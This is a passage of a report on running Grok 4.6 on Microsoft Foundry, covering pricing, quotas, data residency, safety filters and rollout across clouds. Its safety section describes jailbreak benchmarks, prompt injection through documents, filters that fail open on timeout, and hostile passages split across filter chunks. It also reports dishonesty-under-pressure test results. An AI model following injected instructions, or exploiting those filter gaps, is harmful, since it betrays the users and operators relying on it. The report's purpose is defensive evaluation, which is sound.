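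The catalog lists two interfaces for Grok 4.6, Chat Completions and Responses. With Chat Completions, the program sends the whole conversation each time. With Responses, the service can store the conversation and add it to the next request. This saves the developer some work but probably not much money, because the stored history still counts as input each time. Microsoft's documentation on Responses lists only Grok 3 and Grok 4 models, but it describes the list as a selection, and the catalog page is specific to Grok 4.6.

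Both interfaces follow OpenAI's format, so developers can use OpenAI's standard libraries. xAI's example code for streaming (showing the answer piece by piece) would probably print nothing if copied, because it sends a Responses request but reads the text from a field that belongs to Chat Completions.

If the first request fails, the error code usually points to the cause. A 401 error suggests a missing role, and a 404 often means that the program used the model's catalog name instead of the deployment name. A slow request may still be working. Microsoft advises customers to allow up to 29 minutes for reasoning models, which finish all their reasoning before the first word of the answer arrives. A lower reasoning effort can shorten that wait, but streaming doesn't.

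Azure's monitoring tools can track token use, response times and errors for each deployment, and a separate tool tracks spending. Each response includes IDs that Microsoft support can use to find the request. A team that runs agents should also log how many input tokens came from the cache, if the service returns that number, because input costs can more than triple when the cached share falls.

### Who runs the model and where

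Grok 4.6 is a Direct from Azure model, so it runs in Microsoft's data centres and customers pay for it through their Azure subscription. Microsoft promises in its data terms for these models that the model's developer can't see customers' prompts or the answers, and that nobody will use them to train foundation models without the customer's permission. This gives a company a good reason to choose Foundry if it wants to use Grok without sending its documents to SpaceXAI.

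That promise has an exception that matters for Grok 4.6. Microsoft notes in the same terms that models in preview "may employ different privacy practices", including in how it monitors for abuse, but it doesn't specify the differences. Customers should ask Microsoft about these differences before sending confidential documents.

The deployment type determines where Microsoft processes the text and how the customer pays. Not every model supports every type that Microsoft described in June 2026.

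| Deployment type | Where Microsoft processes prompts | Payment | Evidence that Grok 4.6 supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Standard | Any Azure region | By the token | Microsoft announced a price |
| Global Provisioned | Any Azure region | Reserved capacity | General text on the catalog page |
| Global Batch | Any Azure region | Half the Global Standard price | None |
| Data Zone | Within one zone, such as the EU | Standard, provisioned or batch | None |
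| Regional | One region | By the token or reserved capacity | None |

Earlier Grok models give little reason to expect the last three. In May, Microsoft listed its main Grok models only under Global Standard. On 1 September, Microsoft's price page had separate rows for data zones and single regions only for Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, while each newer model had a single row. A European company that must process data inside the EU should assume that Grok 4.6 on Foundry doesn't meet that requirement unless the deployment menu shows a Data Zone option.

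If a customer uses the Responses interface to keep a conversation, Microsoft stores it in the same geography as the customer's Foundry resource, encrypts it and lets the customer delete it. A server in another part of the world may still process the text, even if the stored copy stays in France, for example. Preview models may again be an exception to some of these storage rules.

The available zones change too. In June there were two, the United States and the European Union, but the Japanese company TIMEWELL quotes a 6 September version of the same documentation that adds Asia Pacific. Some employers also use Azure's policy settings to block Global Standard deployments, so their staff may find Grok 4.6 in the catalog but be unable to deploy it.

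Global Standard is the natural choice for a trial. Microsoft routes requests to data centres with free capacity, and the customer pays only for the tokens used. But the service is best-effort, and response times can vary more for customers with heavy, steady traffic. It is also less resilient than its name suggests, because an outage in the primary region affects all the traffic that Microsoft first routed there.

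With provisioned throughput, a customer reserves a fixed number of units of processing capacity and pays for them whether or not it uses them. In return, Microsoft guarantees that capacity and more consistent response times. The amount of text a unit can process depends on the model. Microsoft's announcement includes neither that figure for Grok 4.6 nor a provisioned price, so customers can't yet use it to calculate how much traffic would justify a reservation.

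According to the catalog page, customers can move reserved units between models hosted on Azure. This lowers the risk of reserving capacity for a model that SpaceXAI replaced after 40 days.

### What preview status means for service commitments

Grok 4.6 is labeled both "Direct from Azure" and "preview", and Microsoft's descriptions of these labels conflict. Microsoft says Azure's service-level agreements, in which it promises a certain level of availability, cover Direct from Azure models. But its customer agreement excludes previews from service-level agreements and limited warranties. Microsoft provides previews "as-is" and "with all faults", and customer support may not cover them. A copy of another contract, the Microsoft Cloud Agreement, has the same clause.

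The exclusion almost certainly takes precedence, because it is part of the contract and deals specifically with previews. But both texts are copies on other companies' websites, so customers should check their own agreements. Under its supplemental terms, Microsoft offers Azure previews "for optional evaluation", which is a reasonable way to treat Grok 4.6 for now.

Microsoft goes further with OpenAI's preview models. It advises against using them in production and upgrades every deployment of one to a later preview or a stable version. This appears in the OpenAI part of Microsoft's documentation, so it may not apply to Grok. If Microsoft treats Grok the same way, an agent could behave differently after an upgrade that its owner didn't choose. Rerunning the evaluation questions each month would be a cheap way to notice.

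Microsoft has not announced when Grok 4.6 will leave preview. It brought Grok 4 to Foundry in September 2025 and declared it generally available about five months later, on 27 February 2026 (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). If Grok 4.6 takes as long, it will leave preview in late January 2027, but this is a rough estimate based on only one earlier model.

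### Which quotas apply

Microsoft's table of default quotas doesn't list Grok 4.6, so the row for all remaining models presumably applies. That row allows 400,000 tokens and 1,000 requests a minute, with up to 300 simultaneous requests. The quota is per subscription, per region, and per model or deployment type.

For long prompts, the token limit matters far more than the request limit. A customer could send only two 190,000-token prompts a minute. An agent with 176,000 tokens of history that makes three calls a minute would need 528,000 tokens and exceed the quota on its own. These figures assume that cached text counts towards the quota, which Microsoft's quota documentation does not specify.

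A program that exceeds the quota gets a 429 error with a suggested waiting time, after which it should try again. The customer can also request a larger quota. Microsoft handles these requests in the order it receives them but gives priority to customers who already use their existing quota, and it may turn down others. A company planning a large launch should therefore build up its traffic and apply well in advance.

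Microsoft notes that the quota and the context window are unrelated limits, so a customer with a quota of a million tokens a minute would still face the 200,000-token limit on a single request, if that limit exists.

A customer might currently get more capacity by deploying the model in a second region, but that may not work for long because Microsoft has begun to pool quotas across all regions of a subscription. It started with two speech models and plans to extend pooling to new models and some existing ones.

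### What differs from SpaceXAI's own service

xAI's guide doesn't list the features that differ between the two services, but the published limits and prices show the clearest differences.

| | SpaceXAI's own service | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or served window | 500,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Tokens per minute | 50 million | 400,000 by default |
| Requests per minute | 9,000 | 1,000 by default |
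| Where the model runs | Two US regions | Any Azure region, under Global Standard |
| Higher price for long prompts | From 200,000 tokens | None announced |

SpaceXAI lists a limit of 150 requests a second, or 9,000 a minute, for its own service. That service allows 125 times as many tokens a minute as Foundry does by default. A small team with one or two agents may never notice Foundry's lower limit, but a company that analyses thousands of contracts overnight would need a much larger quota from Microsoft.

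Built-in tools are the least clear difference. Windows Report wrote that Grok 4.3 on Foundry came with web search, search of posts on X, and a tool for running Python code. Microsoft mentions tool use on its catalog page for Grok 4.6 but lists no such tools. Microsoft also states in its data terms that Direct from Azure models don't interact with services that the models' developers run, so it is hard to see how Grok on Foundry could use SpaceXAI's search of X.

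xAI's guide points the same way. In its Foundry example, the developer defines a tool called "search_web", Grok asks to use it, and the developer's program has to carry out the search. A customer who moves an agent from SpaceXAI's service should therefore expect to supply the search and code tools, unless a test request shows that Foundry provides them.

Several basic features carry over. The guide lists streaming, tool calls and structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed format that other software can read. It advises customers to check whether their deployment supports several tool calls at once and image input, though the catalog lists images as an input type for Grok 4.6.

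Microsoft's catalog page doesn't list the four reasoning settings that SpaceXAI advertised for Foundry. The guide's feature table also omits the compaction function of SpaceXAI's own service. The function may still be available on Foundry, but it's safer for developers to plan to have the agent write its own summaries.

### Prices and the 200,000-token threshold

Microsoft announced the following prices for Grok 4.6 under Global Standard. They match SpaceXAI's prices for prompts below 200,000 tokens.

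| Price per million tokens | Foundry | SpaceXAI, prompt below 200,000 tokens | SpaceXAI, prompt of 200,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Output | $6.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |

Azure's price page had no entry for Grok 4.6 on 1 September, so Microsoft's announcement is the better source for its price. Customers may still pay a different amount, because Microsoft's prices depend on the type of agreement, the date of purchase and the exchange rate.

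On SpaceXAI's service, a higher rate applies to every input and output token in a request once the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. With 5,000 tokens of output, a request costs $0.43 if the prompt has 199,999 tokens and $0.86 if it has 200,000. Trimming a prompt from 210,000 to 199,000 tokens therefore cuts the cost by more than half, from $0.90 to about $0.43.

Here is what some larger and smaller requests cost at SpaceXAI's rates, with 5,000 tokens of output for each prompt and nothing in the cache:

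| Request | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt of 190,000 tokens | 0.19 × $2 = $0.38 | 0.005 × $6 = $0.03 | $0.41 |
| One prompt of 300,000 tokens | 0.30 × $4 = $1.20 | 0.005 × $12 = $0.06 | $1.26 |
| Two prompts of 150,000 tokens | 0.30 × $2 = $0.60 | 0.010 × $6 = $0.06 | $0.66 |

Splitting the 300,000-token prompt in two saves 48 percent, even though the customer gets twice as much output. If both halves also had to include the same 49,000 tokens of instructions and background, the two requests would cost about $0.86 together, still well below the $1.26 for the single request.

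Splitting the contracts works for questions that the model can answer one contract at a time, such as what the payment terms are. It works badly for finding contradictions between contracts, since the two that conflict may end up in different halves. Paying the extra 60 cents to keep the contracts together gives the model a chance to detect such conflicts.

On Foundry, the 190,000-token request also costs $0.41. If Microsoft enforces its listed window, Foundry would reject the 300,000-token request, so there would be no price to compare.

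### How prompt caching lowers the bill

Cached input costs a quarter of the normal price, but only the unchanged beginning of a prompt qualifies. If a program puts the current time in the first line of its instructions, everything after that line counts as new input, even if the other 100,000 tokens are identical.

The order of the prompt can therefore matter more than its length. Suppose a customer asks ten questions about the same 190,000-token set of documents on Foundry and gets 5,000 tokens of output each time. If the question comes first, the cache is useless and the ten requests cost $4.10. If the documents come first, the initial request costs $0.41 and each of the others about $0.125, for a total of $1.54.

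That calculation assumes that the documents stay in the cache between questions. Microsoft announced a price for cached input but not how long text stays cached, so a person who asks two questions an hour apart may pay the full price both times.

Caching helps agents most, because they resend almost everything. If an agent works for 40 turns on Foundry and its prompt grows by 4,000 tokens a turn, from 20,000 to 176,000, the average prompt is 98,000 tokens long. The model therefore reads 40 × 98,000 = 3.92 million input tokens. Only 176,000 of those are new, and the other 3,744,000 repeat text the agent has already sent.

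- Without caching, the input costs 3.92 × $2 = $7.84.
- With all repeated text in the cache, it costs 0.176 × $2 + 3.744 × $0.50 = $2.22.

The second figure is the best case. If only 85 percent of the input came from the cache, the low end in Yuan and colleagues' coding runs, the input would cost $2.84. If the cache expired before the last turn, perhaps because the agent waited for a person to approve something, that turn would cost 26 cents more.

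Output adds $0.24 to the bill if the agent writes 1,000 tokens a turn, and $0.72 if it writes 3,000. A higher effort setting raises the output cost. If the prompt and answer share a 200,000-token window, the run also leaves only 24,000 tokens for the last answer, so the program should reserve no more than that.

At the default quota, the same run would take almost ten minutes even if the model answered instantly, again assuming that cached text counts.

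On SpaceXAI's service, the window is large enough for the run to continue for another 40 turns at the same pace. The prompt would cross the price threshold on turn 46 and grow to 336,000 tokens by the end. Even with all repeated text in the cache, the input for the second 40 turns would cost about $10.30, more than four times as much as for the first 40, because the rates double past the threshold and each turn resends a longer history.

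The agent could instead summarise its work after turn 40 and continue from a prompt of 40,000 tokens. The next 40 turns would then stay below the threshold and cost about $2.65 for input, plus roughly 20 cents to produce the summary. By default, Grok Build summarises only when the prompt reaches 425,000 tokens. A developer who wants to save money on SpaceXAI's service could set the agent to summarise just before 200,000 tokens, at the risk of losing a detail it needs later.

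## Safety tests and content filters for Grok on Foundry

Microsoft's standard content filters are on by default for Grok 4.6, but customers should add their own safeguards before using the model for sensitive work. Microsoft found several earlier Grok models less safe than other models it sells. As of 29 August, its catalog page for Grok 4.6 had no safety findings, good or bad. In SpaceXAI's own tests, the model refused almost every openly harmful request. It did much worse in an outside test with disguised requests. SpaceXAI published no test of hostile instructions hidden in documents, a risk that grows with prompt length.

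### The layers between a user and the model

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes. This training is part of the model, so it should work wherever the model runs.

SpaceXAI also adds a system prompt and content filters to its own products. The filters cover child abuse material, self-harm, biological and chemical weapons, and hacking. SpaceXAI uses them on "some deployment surfaces" and doesn't specify whether Foundry is one. Foundry probably isn't, because Microsoft runs the model itself and keeps it separate from SpaceXAI's services.

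Microsoft's own filters are separate, smaller models that check each prompt and each answer. If they flag the prompt, the customer's program gets a 400 error. If they flag the answer, the service normally withholds it. But when a program streams the answer, the user may read the first part before the filters stop the rest.

| Layer | Who controls it | Default for Grok 4.6 on Foundry |
|---|---|---|
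| Training to refuse | SpaceXAI | Always on |
| SpaceXAI's own filters | SpaceXAI | Probably absent |
| Fixed safety prompt | Microsoft | None announced |
| Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Microsoft and the customer | On, at medium severity |
| Detection of users' attempts to get around the rules | Microsoft and the customer | On |
| Detection of copyrighted text and public code in answers | Microsoft and the customer | On |
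| Detection of hostile instructions in documents | Customer | Not on the default list |
| Safety system message | Customer | None until the customer writes one |

Microsoft wrote its list of default filters for OpenAI's models, but the same settings probably apply to Grok. Microsoft assigns one default set, Microsoft.DefaultV2, to the models it sells. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* also gives medium as the standard threshold for text.

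At that threshold, the filters block content of medium or high severity and allow low-severity content, such as scenes in a novel that depict violence without glorifying it. A customer who wants stricter filtering has to choose "Low", which flags content of low, medium or high severity. The names are easy to get wrong, and Microsoft labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, which contradicts its own descriptions of what they flag.

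Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off entirely. The older documentation describes a simple switch for this, so a team that still uses the classic portal should check that filtering is on.

The filters have other gaps:

- They can fail without stopping the request. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response then includes an error message, which the customer's program should look for.
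- Microsoft trained and tested the four harm filters in eight languages, which don't include Russian or Arabic. They may work less well in others.
- The default list has no category for hacking, and it covers weapons only as part of violence. For requests about cyberattacks or dangerous biology, Foundry therefore relies heavily on Grok's own refusals.

Customers can add their own rules. Microsoft offers templates for safety system messages, including one that tells the model not to add facts that aren't in the document it is summarising. An administrator can set minimum filters for every deployment in a subscription. Foundry also has a testing tool that uses one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to attack the customer's application and another to grade the results.

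### Microsoft's findings on earlier Grok models

Microsoft first limited Grok 4 to selected customers after red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, produced "ugly" findings, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*. When Microsoft opened access more widely, it stressed that content filtering was on by default. Microsoft also said that it was working on new safety scores and that Grok 4 was not a model to "deploy and forget", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*.

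On Grok 4's catalog page, Microsoft called the model "less aligned than other models evaluated". It had found that Grok 4 posed a higher risk of harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards.) Microsoft told customers to run their own evaluations before using Grok 4 in production.

Outside tests from the same year support that judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives Grok 4 the lowest average score of six models, 0.84 out of 1, and GPT-5 the highest, 0.98. Most of the gap comes from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Grok 4 scored 0.40 on it and GPT-5 scored 0.98. Grok 4 scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other four tests.

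The system prompt made a big difference to Grok 4. CyberScoop quoted Dorian Granoša of the security company SplxAI, who found the model "not suitable for enterprise usage" without one. Moneypenny wrote that Microsoft's evaluations of the next model, Grok 4.1 Fast, indicated higher risks than other models on Azure, and that Microsoft had added a safety prompt that customers cannot turn off. This protects customers who don't write their own prompt, but only as long as the model follows it. A filter can still catch a harmful answer after a jailbreak has succeeded.

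The page for Grok 4.2 repeats the warning about Grok 4.1 and has no finding specific to Grok 4.2, so it is unclear whether Microsoft tested Grok 4.2 separately.

Microsoft found Grok 4.3 "less safe than other models evaluated" and cited "significantly higher jailbreak success rates". It required customers to use safety system messages and content filtering, which it had said only that they "should" use with Grok 4, and warned that these measures would probably not remove all the risks. This warning was still online on 21 September, almost four weeks after Grok 4.6 joined the catalog.

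The Grok 4.6 page has no such warning, no section on safety evaluations and no required safeguards. Microsoft lists only uses it considers out of scope, such as attempts to bypass the built-in safety mechanisms and work that needs guaranteed factual accuracy without independent checks. Argon Systems' copy of the launch announcement contains no safety findings either.

The missing warning is not evidence that Grok became safer. Microsoft may have found an improvement, but it may also have published the page before finishing its tests, or used a shorter template. Microsoft would have had good reason to announce clearly better results after its warnings about earlier models. It makes sense for customers to check the live page and its benchmark tab, where Microsoft put the safety scores for Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, and to follow the Grok 4.3 requirements until they find results for Grok 4.6 there.

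### What SpaceXAI measured

SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 model card on 17 August, five days after publishing it. The company corrected results on four evaluations, three of which concern safety: HackerBench (cybersecurity), self-harm and MASK (honesty). It didn't list the old numbers, so readers of the new card can't tell how large the errors were or whether they had made the model look better. The figures here are the corrected ones.

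| Failure rate (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Child safety requests answered | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Jailbreaks over long conversations | not listed | 1.0% |
| Self-harm and crisis conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonesty under pressure (MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
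| Giving in to a user's wrong answer | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Unsupported or invented claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably than Grok 4.5. That holds for ordinary harmful requests and the standard jailbreaks, but five of the nine rates got worse, though all are still low. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many prompts these tests used, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The rise on StrongREJECT deserves more attention than the rest because it is an established test from outside the company.

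To test how Grok handles harmful requests, SpaceXAI wrote prompts whose intent ranges from obvious to well hidden and had a second model judge the replies. The self-harm test is stricter, because Grok also fails if it refuses without pointing the user to sources of help, or if it misses an implied crisis. MASK tests whether a model states what it believes when the prompt pressures it to lie. SpaceXAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play doesn't count as a lie, so its scores can't be compared with other models' standard MASK scores.

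In its cybersecurity tests, SpaceXAI measured Grok's ability with the safeguards off and its refusals with them on. Grok's ability to reproduce known software flaws barely changed, from 79.0 to 79.7 percent on CyberGym. Its score rose from 35.2 to 39.8 percent for exploiting flaws in web applications, and from 49.4 to 58.7 percent for fixing insecure code. These results broadly support SpaceXAI's claim that the gains are mostly in defence, though the model also got somewhat better at attacking.

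In HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own test, Grok 4.6 with its safeguards on complied with 6.9 percent of the harmful or borderline requests and refused none of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7 percent of the harmful or borderline ones. Many of the requests are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful purposes, so a rival whose developer permits more security research would score worse even if its safeguards worked as intended.

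In biology, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, up from 65.5. Its score rose from 71.1 to 80.7 percent on practical laboratory questions but fell from 87.0 to 79.6 percent on finding the main mistake in a laboratory protocol. SpaceXAI concludes that the model's dual-use knowledge is below the safety thresholds in its risk framework. The card doesn't give numbers for those thresholds, so readers can't tell how close the model comes to them.

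Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in SpaceXAI's biological and chemical tests. Grok 4.5 had refused 97.9 percent in the biological tests and 96.7 percent in the chemical tests. The tests also included harmless questions, but SpaceXAI doesn't report how many of them the model refused.

SpaceXAI ran its refusal and jailbreak tests with its production safeguards in place. On Foundry, Microsoft's filters probably replace SpaceXAI's, so the same attacks could succeed more often or less often than in those tests.

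### Outside tests

LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological work, gave Grok 4.6 a harder version of the refusal test. Its benchmark mixes routine research tasks with 46 that look routine but hide a hazard, so a model has to inspect the data to tell them apart. Grok refused 59.2 percent of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, according to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). Grok was the only model to score above 50 percent on both.

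Grok was the best model in this test but still failed to refuse about four in ten hazardous tasks. This result differs from the perfect score in SpaceXAI's card largely because the tests were designed differently. Refusing a dangerous question is much easier than noticing that an ordinary-looking file is part of a dangerous project.

LatchBio also found that nearly all the refusals came from the model itself rather than from filters around it, so this behaviour should carry over to a cloud that lacks SpaceXAI's filters. But the version of Grok 4.6 that SpaceXAI was serving by 1 September did significantly better than the versions LatchBio had tested earlier, so SpaceXAI had evidently changed the model without changing its name. Microsoft's page gives only "Version: 1", so it is unclear whether Foundry customers have the improved model.

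The harshest outside results concern Grok 4.5. Two weeks before Grok 4.6 came out, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes an automated search for jailbreaks in four leading models. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

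- Grok 4.5: $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field, and $24 for one in hacking alone
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: less than $300
- Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none found, and an estimated cost of more than $14,000

SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment on these results. Its own card puts Grok 4.5's failure rate on standard jailbreaks at 0.73 percent. That figure and the $58 universal jailbreak can both be true, because SpaceXAI averaged over a large set of attacks, most of which fail, while FAR.AI searched for the few that work. An attacker needs only one that works, so FAR.AI's measure is the better guide to what a determined person could do, though an average is more useful for estimating how a model behaves with ordinary users.

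Grok 4.6 has a far lower failure rate on standard jailbreaks, so SpaceXAI may have fixed some of these weaknesses. Its higher failure rate on StrongREJECT is a reason to doubt that SpaceXAI fixed them all. FAR.AI notes that its dollar figures depend on its own tools, and that withstanding the search does not prove that a model is secure.

Results also depend on the length of the attacker's conversation with the model. Conley and Chang (*Proprietary Problems*, 2026) tested commercial models for Cisco with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. SpaceXAI's 1.0 percent figure for long conversations is therefore a useful addition to the card, but it is hard to interpret without a figure for Grok 4.5 or any rival.

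### What long prompts add to the risk

A model receives its instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens. If a document contains an instruction, the model may follow it even though the user never asked for that. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is especially dangerous for agents, which read web pages, emails and files written by strangers and can act on what they read.

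Longer inputs leave more room for such text. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction. A prompt with ten documents would then include one about 0.1 percent of the time, and a prompt with 300 documents about 3 percent of the time. An agent that read 300 new documents every working day would encounter one about every seven weeks. Models might also follow the safety rules at the start of a long prompt less closely, since they tend to use information less reliably in long inputs. However, the studies described earlier measured how well models answered questions, not whether they followed their rules.

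SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 has no test of prompt injection, although the company published one for an earlier model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, which tests agents on data that contains hostile instructions. According to the same card, Grok 4.20 answered almost no harmful requests in chat but had a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent. Good results in chat are therefore little assurance that a model is safe as an agent. Grok 4.6 may do better on both agent tests, but customers have no published figures for it.

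Foundry has two defences against hostile text in documents, and customers have to set up both. The first scans documents for hidden instructions. The second, which Microsoft calls Spotlighting, encodes documents in base-64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's words.

Spotlighting is poorly suited to long documents. Its base-64 encoding makes a text a third longer and breaks up the common words that tokenizers store as single tokens. If the encoded text averages two characters per token, a 40,000-token report would become about 120,000 tokens, and its input cost would rise from 8 to about 24 cents. A 100,000-token report would become about 300,000 tokens and exceed the window that Microsoft lists for Grok 4.6. Microsoft warns that Spotlighting can push large documents over the limit. Spotlighting also works only through Chat Completions, so agents that use the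 Responses interface can't use it.

Long prompts also give the filters more to check. Customers who call Microsoft's filtering service separately can send at most 10,000 characters per call, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. At about six characters per English word, including the space, a 200,000-token prompt would need 84 to 96 calls and a 500,000-token prompt 210 to 240. The paid tier allows 1,000 calls every ten seconds, so the rate limit is rarely a problem. A more serious problem is that splitting a prompt can divide a hostile passage into two parts that each look harmless. Overlapping the pieces reduces that risk.

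The filters built into a Foundry deployment may handle long prompts differently. But requests go through unfiltered when a filter times out, so a program that sends very long prompts has even more reason to check each response for the error message.

False alarms also become more likely. A 190,000-token case file from a criminal trial may contain one passage that the violence filter flags, and the service would then reject the whole request. Microsoft notes in its older documentation that customers pay for the model call even if the filter blocks it. Customers can set a model's filters to report matches without blocking them, which suits a legal team better than a public chatbot.

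No filter catches everything, so the damage from a miss depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read files and write summaries is much safer than one that can also send email or run code, which should need a person's approval for anything hard to undo. Microsoft can scan an agent's tool calls and their results, but this feature is in preview and covers only agents built in Foundry Agent Service. A custom set of filters on an agent replaces the set on the underlying model. If the agent's set has no violence filter for tool results, nothing will check them for violence, however strict the model's own settings are.

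## How Grok reached Azure and the other large clouds

Microsoft began offering Grok models in May 2025, nearly 13 months before Amazon, but it had lost that lead by August 2026. Amazon and Google both offered Grok 4.6 before Microsoft did, and both released it for general use, while Microsoft offered only a preview. The companies mention growing interest in Grok but give no figures, so it is hard to tell how many customers use it on these clouds.

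### Grok on Azure since 2025

| Model | Added to Azure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini | 19 May 2025 | Retired on 1 May 2026 |
| Grok 4 Fast, two versions | September 2025 | Retired on 1 May 2026 |
| Grok 4 | 29 September 2025 | Generally available from 27 February 2026 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two versions | 27 February and 4 March 2026 | Generally available by June 2026 |
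| Grok 4.20, two versions | 8 April 2026 | Preview, due to retire on 6 April 2027 |
| Grok 4.3 | May 2026 | Preview at launch |
| Grok 4.6 | 26 August 2026 | Preview at launch |

The retirement dates come from a schedule Microsoft had online in June 2026. A coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, also joined the catalog in 2025 and was still there.

Customers could use Grok 3 free for its first two weeks. *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) called the launch a sign of Microsoft's support for a variety of models, "rather than relying on a single model provider". It didn't name that provider, but readers would have thought of OpenAI, whose models Microsoft had built its AI business around.

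Grok 4 took longer to reach Azure. xAI released it in July 2025, just after an earlier version of the chatbot had praised Hitler on X. Microsoft offers most of OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, a repost of a press report. But Microsoft held a private trial of Grok 4 first and didn't open the model to everyone until 29 September, nearly twelve weeks after xAI's release, when it published *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

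The caution applied mainly to the flagship. Microsoft already had three smaller Grok models in the catalog when Grok 4 arrived. Tom's Hardware noted that, among other clouds, only Oracle offered Grok 4 at that point.

Grok 4 was the first xAI model to leave preview on Foundry, according to Microsoft (2026). By then, Grok 3 had been on Azure for nine months and had two months left, so it probably spent its whole time there as a preview. Grok 4.6 could also remain a preview throughout its time on Foundry.

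Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of the next model's release. *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced a public preview on 8 April, but Microsoft's May round-up said "Grok 4.2" had a general release in March. The two names refer to the same model, and the round-up is probably wrong, since the June schedule still lists the model as a preview.

Grok 4.5 apparently never joined the catalog. Microsoft listed eight Grok models there on 5 October. The June schedule listed six active Grok models but left out Grok 4.3. Adding Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 makes eight, so Grok 4.5 could be among them only if Microsoft had removed an older model since June. Microsoft hasn't explained the omission. Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's newest model for only 35 days, so Microsoft may have moved on to its successor before finishing the listing.

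### Two weeks in August

Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August on SpaceXAI's own service, in Grok Build and in Cursor, which SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. Four other services added it within two weeks.

| Service | Start date | Status | Where the model runs | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's own service | 12 August | Released | Two US regions | SpaceXAI |
| GitHub Copilot | 14 August | Gradual rollout | Not stated | Not stated |
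| Amazon Bedrock | 18 August | Generally available | Oregon, the US or worldwide, as the customer chooses | Amazon |
| Google Cloud | 21 August | Generally available | US | Presumably Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | 26 August | Public preview | Any Azure region, under Global Standard | Microsoft |

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added Grok 4.6 to its coding assistant, Copilot, twelve days before the model reached Foundry. It did so after internal tests in which the model did well on long tasks in a terminal. Administrators of business accounts have to switch it on. Since Microsoft was willing to offer the model that early, the delay on Foundry more likely came from the work of hosting, testing and pricing it than from doubts about selling it.

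Amazon added xAI to Bedrock only in June, when its cloud division, AWS, published *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Amazon's documentation gives 18 August as the launch date for Grok 4.6. The public announcements followed a day later, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) called the model "generally available". In late August, Bedrock therefore offered customers a finished product, while Foundry offered a trial version of the same model with a smaller context window.

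Amazon also gives customers more control over where their text goes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes two kinds of routing, one that stays within the United States and one that can use data centres anywhere. Customers can also keep requests only in Oregon. The US and Oregon options each cost 10 percent more than worldwide routing.

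Customers outside the United States have less choice over where their requests are processed. They can call Grok 4.6 from 28 of the 32 Amazon regions that offer it, but only with worldwide routing, so a bank in Frankfurt that sends a request to a local address has no guarantee that it will be processed in Europe. Google also offers a global address, but lists only the United States as a place where the model processes text. None of the three clouds advertises a way to keep Grok 4.6 processing within the EU.

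On 28 August, AWS (2026) added the model to GovCloud, a separate group of data centres for US public bodies and their contractors. Microsoft's launch announcement mentions only Global Standard, which would not suit an agency that has to keep its data in the US.

### What SpaceXAI gets from the clouds

A large company usually has to approve a new supplier before sending it any data. Its lawyers negotiate a contract, its security staff check how the supplier protects information, and its finance department sets up payments. This can take months. If the company already has an Azure account, much of that work is done. Microsoft sells Grok directly, so the customer doesn't need a contract with SpaceXAI to try it.

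The customer still has to review the model, and Microsoft's safety warnings about earlier versions make that review more important. But the customer can start by deploying the model and asking it a few test questions instead of going through a purchasing process.

AWS's *ICYMI* (2026), a recap of that August's updates, says Bedrock has more than 225,000 active customers, including over 80 percent of the Fortune 100. SpaceXAI would need a very large sales force to sign even a small part of them directly.

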